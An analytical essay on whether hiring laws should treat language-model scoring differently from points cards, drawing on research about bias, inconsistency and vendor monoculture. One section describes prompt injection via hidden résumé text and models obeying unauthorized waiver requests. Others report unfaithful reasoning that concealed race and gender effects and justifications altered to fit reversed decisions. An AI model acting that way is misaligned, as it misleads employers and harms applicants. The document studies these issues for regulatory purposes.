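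Many people saw the fault in Robodebt's rule, but being able to read the rule did not give them the power to change it. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the government that replaced the one responsible, accuses ministers of dismissing or ignoring warnings for almost five years. That government had a political motive to make the accusation, but the tribunal decisions support it.

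MiDAS ran for the shortest time, although its rules were probably the hardest of the three for outsiders to read. They were in software from private vendors, and claimants saw only the accusations. Its errors came to light because so many of the people it accused knew they had done nothing wrong.

The argument that rules are easy to correct is stronger once officials have decided to act. The Dutch minister could drop the profile at once and switch to random checks, and Michigan could put staff back in charge of fraud decisions. But an agency can switch off a learned model just as fast. Repairing a system is a better test of whether its rules are easy to correct, and Michigan did poorly at that. Years later, state auditors found that the agency had still not programmed MiDAS correctly, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. By then the agency was also erring in claimants' favor, setting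 penalties too low in about half of the fraud cases.

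## What is different about scoring by language models

A person could work out a DUO risk score or a Robodebt debt by hand, but not version D's rating of Ruth's paragraph about the angry customer. The managers' card in version A uses only four answers, but any part of the text a language model receives can change its rating, including Ruth's choice of words and, if the software passes it on, her name.

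These differences are the best reason for a law to treat language models separately. But the evidence for them goes out of date quickly, because developers have replaced most of the models that researchers tested before 2025.

### One applicant, several scores

Employers can turn off the random word choice that makes version D's ratings vary between runs. Some variation may remain, so Roy and colleagues still ran each of their 210 test résumés through each of four models 20 times.

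The wording of the prompt may affect scores more than chance does. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested language models as graders of other AI systems, not job applicants. Changing the randomness setting moved one model's overall agreement with the benchmark by at most 0.6 percentage points, while changing the prompt's format moved agreement by more than 5 points in one test. But an average can hide changes that matter to individuals. If ten applicants gain a mark on a second run and ten others lose one, the average stays the same, but different people could get interviews.

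The applicant's wording also affects the result. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that rewording résumés without changing the competence they described flipped the results of language-model screeners in 28.5% to 45.6% of cases. The screeners were small open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures probably overstate the problem for the larger models that vendors can use.

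Roy and colleagues used larger models and still found that résumé order mattered. When comparing two résumés, the models picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Two of the four models picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer that sends applications to such a model in order of arrival could favor people who applied later.

A rubric like the one in version D doesn't guarantee careful scoring either. The researchers removed required qualifications from résumés and asked the models to check for them. The best model detected 87% of the removals and the worst only 26%.

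A language model can score candidates consistently and still be useless for choosing between them. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), nine language models acted as HR managers and assessed completed questionnaires. None rated any candidate "Not Recommended", and two gave every candidate the same result.

People are inconsistent too. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), four professional evaluators rated the same 100 job interviews. Their scores had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and also varied with the time of day. A language model may therefore be at least as consistent as the recruiters it replaces, but it is less consistent than a points card, which gives Ruth 25 every time.

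### Signals that nobody chose

The managers decided that weekends and shop work should count, but when a language model scores a paragraph, nobody has decided which details should affect the score. The model's training text links names, colleges and turns of phrase to particular groups of people, and those links may affect the score. Researchers usually test for this by changing only the name on an application.

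The largest recent test of this kind is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications with typically Black or White names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved applicants with White names for a phone screen 2.12 percentage points more often. That is close to the 1.6-point gap an earlier field experiment found among large US employers. But every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or one favouring Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

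Those prompts were short. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with similarly simple prompts and found little bias when the prompt also told the model not to discriminate. They then added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompts kept the same warnings against bias.

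Telling a model to ignore a signal is evidently not a reliable fix. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women on Japanese résumés even when told to disregard name and gender. Removing names isn't a complete fix either. Karvonen and Marks found a racial gap when only a college affiliation hinted at the candidate's race. They had more success when they located and neutralised the patterns in the model's internal calculations that tracked race and gender, which kept the gaps below 2.5 points. An employer that rents a model over the internet usually can't do this, because it has no access to those calculations.

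Not every recent audit finds a tilt towards minorities. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used anonymised résumés with subtle cultural markers. In a check with four smaller models and two reworded prompts, résumés with Chinese or Caucasian markers had the highest average score in all eight runs, and those with Malay or Tamil markers had the lowest in seven.

Roy and colleagues found no significant difference in average scores between surnames linked to India's officially disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames, but some individual gaps were wide. One model scored the same IT résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such pairs after scoring a large number of résumés, so some of the gaps may be due to chance. If the cut-off were 60, an applicant who scored 55 would be rejected whether the cause was her name or chance.

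*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) covers a less direct use, in which a model only summarises résumés for somebody else to assess. Across nearly one million summaries, the facts stayed largely the same when the applicant's name changed. The evaluative language varied slightly, mostly at the extremes, and the researchers warn that an ordinary fairness audit might miss this variation.

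The recent evidence therefore doesn't show that language models in general discriminate against Black or female applicants, or that they treat everyone alike. The direction and size of the gap between groups depend on the model, the prompt and the task, so an employer can't rely on an audit of somebody else's setup.

A points card passes every name test because it never uses the applicant's name. It would still pass if awarding points for weekend availability led it to reject mothers far more often than other applicants. Name tests therefore can't replace comparing the groups' actual selection rates, whether a card or a language model does the scoring.

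### Reasons that don't explain the score

If Ruth asks why version A rejected her, the chain can give her the whole calculation, in which she lost 20 points for leaving two jobs early and missed the cut-off by 5. If she asks about version D, the model can write a fluent explanation, but it generates that explanation the same way it generates any other text, with no guarantee that it matches what produced the rating.

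Karvonen and Marks tested this with Claude 4 Sonnet, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or gender changed. Neither race nor gender appeared in the written reasoning for any of them, so a recruiter who read the explanations one at a time would have had no reason to suspect that either had affected the decision.

Explanations can also change to suit a decision. Roy and colleagues collected 2,191 cases in which someone without authority gave an instruction meant to reverse a model's decision. The decision changed in 93 cases, and in all of them the model's justification had a new problem. In one, the model changed its finding on a requirement from "not met" to "met", although the résumé was the same. New problems appeared in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same.

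This matters for laws that entitle people to reasons for a decision, such as Colorado's act and the US rules on credit refusals. An employer could formally comply by forwarding whatever the model wrote, and the applicant might then dispute a reason on appeal that had no effect on the result.

A better way to find out what a model rewards is to change the input and compare the scores. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* randomly varied the features of invented freelancers and used regression to estimate how much each feature changed the score. The result resembles a points card for the model, but it describes the average case and can't explain why Ruth got 1 mark for fetching her manager. To investigate that, the chain could change one thing in her answer and score it again. If adding "and he left happy with his refund" raises her total from 3 to 5, she probably missed out on the interview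 because she left out the outcome.

### Writing for the machine

Applicants now use language models too, which may affect how employers' models rate them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people wrote before such tools were common. Most models strongly favoured their own versions over the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

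The models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are no longer current, and the shortlists were simulations. The researchers also reduced the bias by 17% to 63% with simple measures, such as telling the model to ignore who wrote the résumé or combining its vote with those of smaller models. But the problem is a new one. Ruth's ticks on a questionnaire have no style, so no software could improve her score under version A without changing the facts. (It could still advise her to lie.)

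Some applicants go further and hide text in their résumés, for example in white letters on a white background. The employer's software extracts the text, but a human reader never sees it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden text of this kind in about 1% (*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, 2026).

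Zhang and colleagues found that more than 90% of the text hidden in résumés contained no instructions, only extra skills or invented experience, although popular accounts usually describe a hidden order to the AI to recommend the candidate. Adding skills or experience this way also works on older software that counts keywords, including software whose rules people wrote by hand. Only the remaining cases, fewer than one résumé in a thousand, exploit a weakness specific to language models, which may follow instructions they find in the material they are supposed to assess.

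Three of the four models that Roy and colleagues tested often followed instructions in résumés when no protection was in place. Warning the models and marking the résumé text as untrusted greatly reduced this for two of them, but the third kept following the instructions. The researchers also had a recruiter without the necessary authority ask the models to waive a requirement. The models complied 65% of the time when the prompt contained only the hiring rule, and about 1% of the time with explicit permissions and marked requests. With version A, a recruiter who wanted to waive a requirement would have to edit the points or the result.

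### When the vendor changes the model

The chain may rent its language model from a vendor, which may rent it from a developer. Either company could replace the model without the chain's managers doing anything, and the software would keep returning ratings in the same format.

The same score might not mean the same thing when it comes from different language models. Roy and colleagues asked each model for a score from 0 to 100 and, separately, for a decision to shortlist or reject. The cut-off that best matched each model's own decisions was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the other two. If an employer set its cut-off at 73 and its vendor then switched to the model with the cut-off of 53, applicants with scores in the 60s would fail, although the new model would usually have shortlisted them.

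An update can also change which group has an advantage. In tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points, while GPT-4o-mini disfavoured them by 0.61 points. GPT-5.4-mini disfavoured them by 0.14 points, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. An audit of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. New York City lets an employer rely on an audit for up to a year, and a vendor could easily change models more than once in that time.

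Neither study followed a real employer through an update, so it is not known how often this happens unnoticed. Other hosted scoring systems also carry this risk. A vendor that hosts boosted trees can retrain them overnight, and one that hosts a points card can edit it, though anyone who compares the old and new cards can see exactly what changed.

### The same people rejected everywhere

If many employers use one vendor, they may all turn away an applicant whom the vendor's software scores badly. The best evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that had applicants play short online games and scored their play with machine learning.

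The software didn't recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers usually rejected those. If the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would be recommended for none (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). The actual figure was 10%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. Forty-two of the models served more than one employer, so a person's applications to different employers could get the same score.

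One explanation is that some people are poor candidates for any job. To test this, Bommasani and colleagues had 495 of the company's models score a sample of 939 applicants. Every applicant passed at least 52 of the models, so the software didn't rate any of them as unemployable, but they would have needed to apply widely to find a model that passed them.

The researchers also compared their results with a study that had sent fictitious résumés to 108 large US companies, where rejections looked independent. This comparison is less convincing than it seems, because that study used résumés designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so recruiters deciding separately would still agree about some of them.

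The pymetrics models were closer to version C than to version D, and gave the same result every time. Repeated rejection can therefore happen without language models. A vendor could cause it with version A by selling the same points card to fifty shops, and the honesty tests of the 1980s raised the same worry.

Language models could make it more common for the same applicant to be rejected by many employers, because employers that choose different models may still get similar answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%, and it was higher when all the firms used the same one. Some of these applicants may have been bad fits, so the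 20% may not all be error.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the worry is often overstated. Once the highest-ranked candidates have taken jobs, the next firm must go further down the same list, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. The number of people without jobs may be the same as when every firm has its own method, but they will probably be different people, and a shared error will keep counting against the same ones. This argument also fits rankings better than a fixed cut-off like the one that rejects Ruth, which doesn't fall when stronger candidates find work elsewhere.

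### Do language models choose better people?

A fair comparison has to include the benefits, and several field experiments suggest that they are considerable.

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. An earlier summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also gives increases of 18% in job starts and 17% in the number still employed after 30 days. The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

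But the AI only asked the questions. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made every decision, so the experiment provides good evidence about interviewing by AI but almost none about scoring by AI.

In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) studied a language model that both interviewed applicants for technical jobs and rated their skills. Recruiters drew up shortlists with or without its report. A hiring manager then interviewed the candidates without knowing which shortlist they came from. In the first experiment, 46% of candidates from the AI-informed shortlists passed, compared with 29% of the others. The second experiment, with 34,493 applications, found a gap of 20 percentage points, but few candidates reached the final interview, and the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect.

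Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the system. Passing an interview also isn't the same as doing the job well. About 75% of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it. A tool can improve an employer's shortlist while taking half an hour from each of thousands of applicants or leading them to drop out.

Avery and colleagues come closest to comparing AI scores with human ones. A commercial tool and professional evaluators scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews by the same criteria. The tool gave women and members of under-represented minorities higher scores than the evaluators did. Men made up 63% of the top tenth by the evaluators' scores and 42% by the tool's. The tool's scores were generally at least twice as good as the evaluators' at predicting who, a year later, had found a new job or held a senior one.

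That tool isn't quite version D, however. It uses an older kind of language model to turn the transcript into numbers and a second model to produce the score. Its developer trained the second model on more than 125,000 interviews that experts had already rated. A general-purpose model with a rubric hasn't been fitted to scoring interviews in this way, so the tool's success may not carry over. None of these experiments tested a language model against a points card or a conventional psychometric test, the comparison that would matter most for deciding whether to regulate them differently.

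### Common duties and special ones

The evidence supports extra checks for language models, but it doesn't justify exempting points cards from the checks that suit both. A law can cover both by defining its scope by function, and then vary some of the duties by technique. Here is how this might apply to Ruth's retail chain.

| Duty | Version A: managers' points | Version D: language model with a rubric |
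|---|---|---|
| Notice, correction of facts and appeal to a person | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing selection rates between groups, for each job | Yes | Yes |
| Checking scores against how people do in the job | Yes | Yes |
| Giving reasons | Read them off the card | Test them by changing the answer and scoring it again |
| Scoring the same answer repeatedly | Pointless | Yes |
| Changing the wording or the name | Pointless | Yes |
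| Searching for hidden text | Pointless | Yes |
| Testing again after a change | When managers change the points or cut-off | Also when anyone changes the model or prompt |

For version D, suppose the chain scores Ruth's answer 20 times, and she gets 3 marks in 14 runs and 4 in the other 6. The cut-off is 4, so on a single run she has a 30% chance of an interview. If the chain averaged the runs, she would get 3.3 and it would reject her every time. Averaging removes the luck but doesn't show that 3.3 is the right mark. It might be better to send applicants whose result changes between runs to a manager.

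The chain could then replace "I stayed calm and fetched my manager" with "I de-escalated the situation and involved my supervisor". Both sentences describe the same behaviour, so if she passes with the second one, the model is scoring office vocabulary more highly. Running either test on version A would be pointless, because 20 + 10 + 15 − 20 is always 25.

The first three rows matter just as much for the card. The managers may be wrong about weekends, and only results can show it. Outcome tests don't depend on technique. For example, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares several language models with an existing hiring model on the same real résumés, measuring both accuracy and adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues show why the comparison has to cover each job separately. Across all positions, the pymetrics software recommended Black applicants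 90% as often as White applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But it had an adverse impact on Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions they could test.

An appeal to a person is also useful for both versions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which applicants thought better of an employer when a manager reviewed their rejection by AI. These findings don't show whether the manager catches mistakes.

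### Who supports this design, and what could go wrong

O'Shaughnessy, who advised regulators to start with a broad definition and narrow it later, comes close to proposing it. He also suggests that legislators write the broad definition and leave precise technical ones to agencies, which can update them faster. Canada's directive and the US credit rules already take a similar approach. Roy and colleagues recommend much the same thing for language models, though not as a law, with a new assessment when an employer changes the model, prompt or screening rules.

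One objection is that a shop owner who can barely keep up with tax law would have to work out which of eight duties apply. A vendor could do only some of the work, because the results depend on the employer's own prompt and cut-off. The special tests are easy to automate, since a program can rescore old applications. The common duties are harder, because a very small shop can't collect enough results to test either version. If such a shop deserves an exemption, it is because of its size rather than its technique.

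A more serious objection is that the design only moves the boundary dispute from whether a system is AI to whether it needs the special tests. This is true, but much less would depend on the answer. An employer that wins the argument about technique under New York City's law owes applicants nothing under that law. Under the combined design, it would avoid some rewording tests but still owe Ruth notice, reasons and an appeal.

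The law could also make these disputes rarer by tying each special duty to the property that makes it useful, rather than to a label such as "language model". An employer would test different wordings if its system scores free text, and repeat the scoring if the same input can produce different results. This would resolve some of the awkward cases above. The employer would need to repeat the scoring if a spreadsheet calls a language model for each applicant, but not if a language model writes a points card and the software then only adds up the points.

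Some cases would still be hard, such as one where the chain keeps the managers' card but has a language model fill it in from each applicant's résumé. The points would be added correctly, but the model might count "assistant manager, 2022 to present" as shop work on one résumé and miss it on another. The wording tests should then apply to the step that reads the résumé, even though people wrote every point on the card. A vendor might well object that this step is mere data entry.

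The special duties would also give employers a reason to choose version A. Technique-based definitions create the same incentive, but here it is weaker because the chain would save only the cost of the extra tests. It would still have to compare selection rates and check the managers' hunches against results, so it couldn't escape scrutiny by throwing away its hiring records. If an employer drops a language model because it can't show that the model gives the same mark to the same answer, applicants may be better off.
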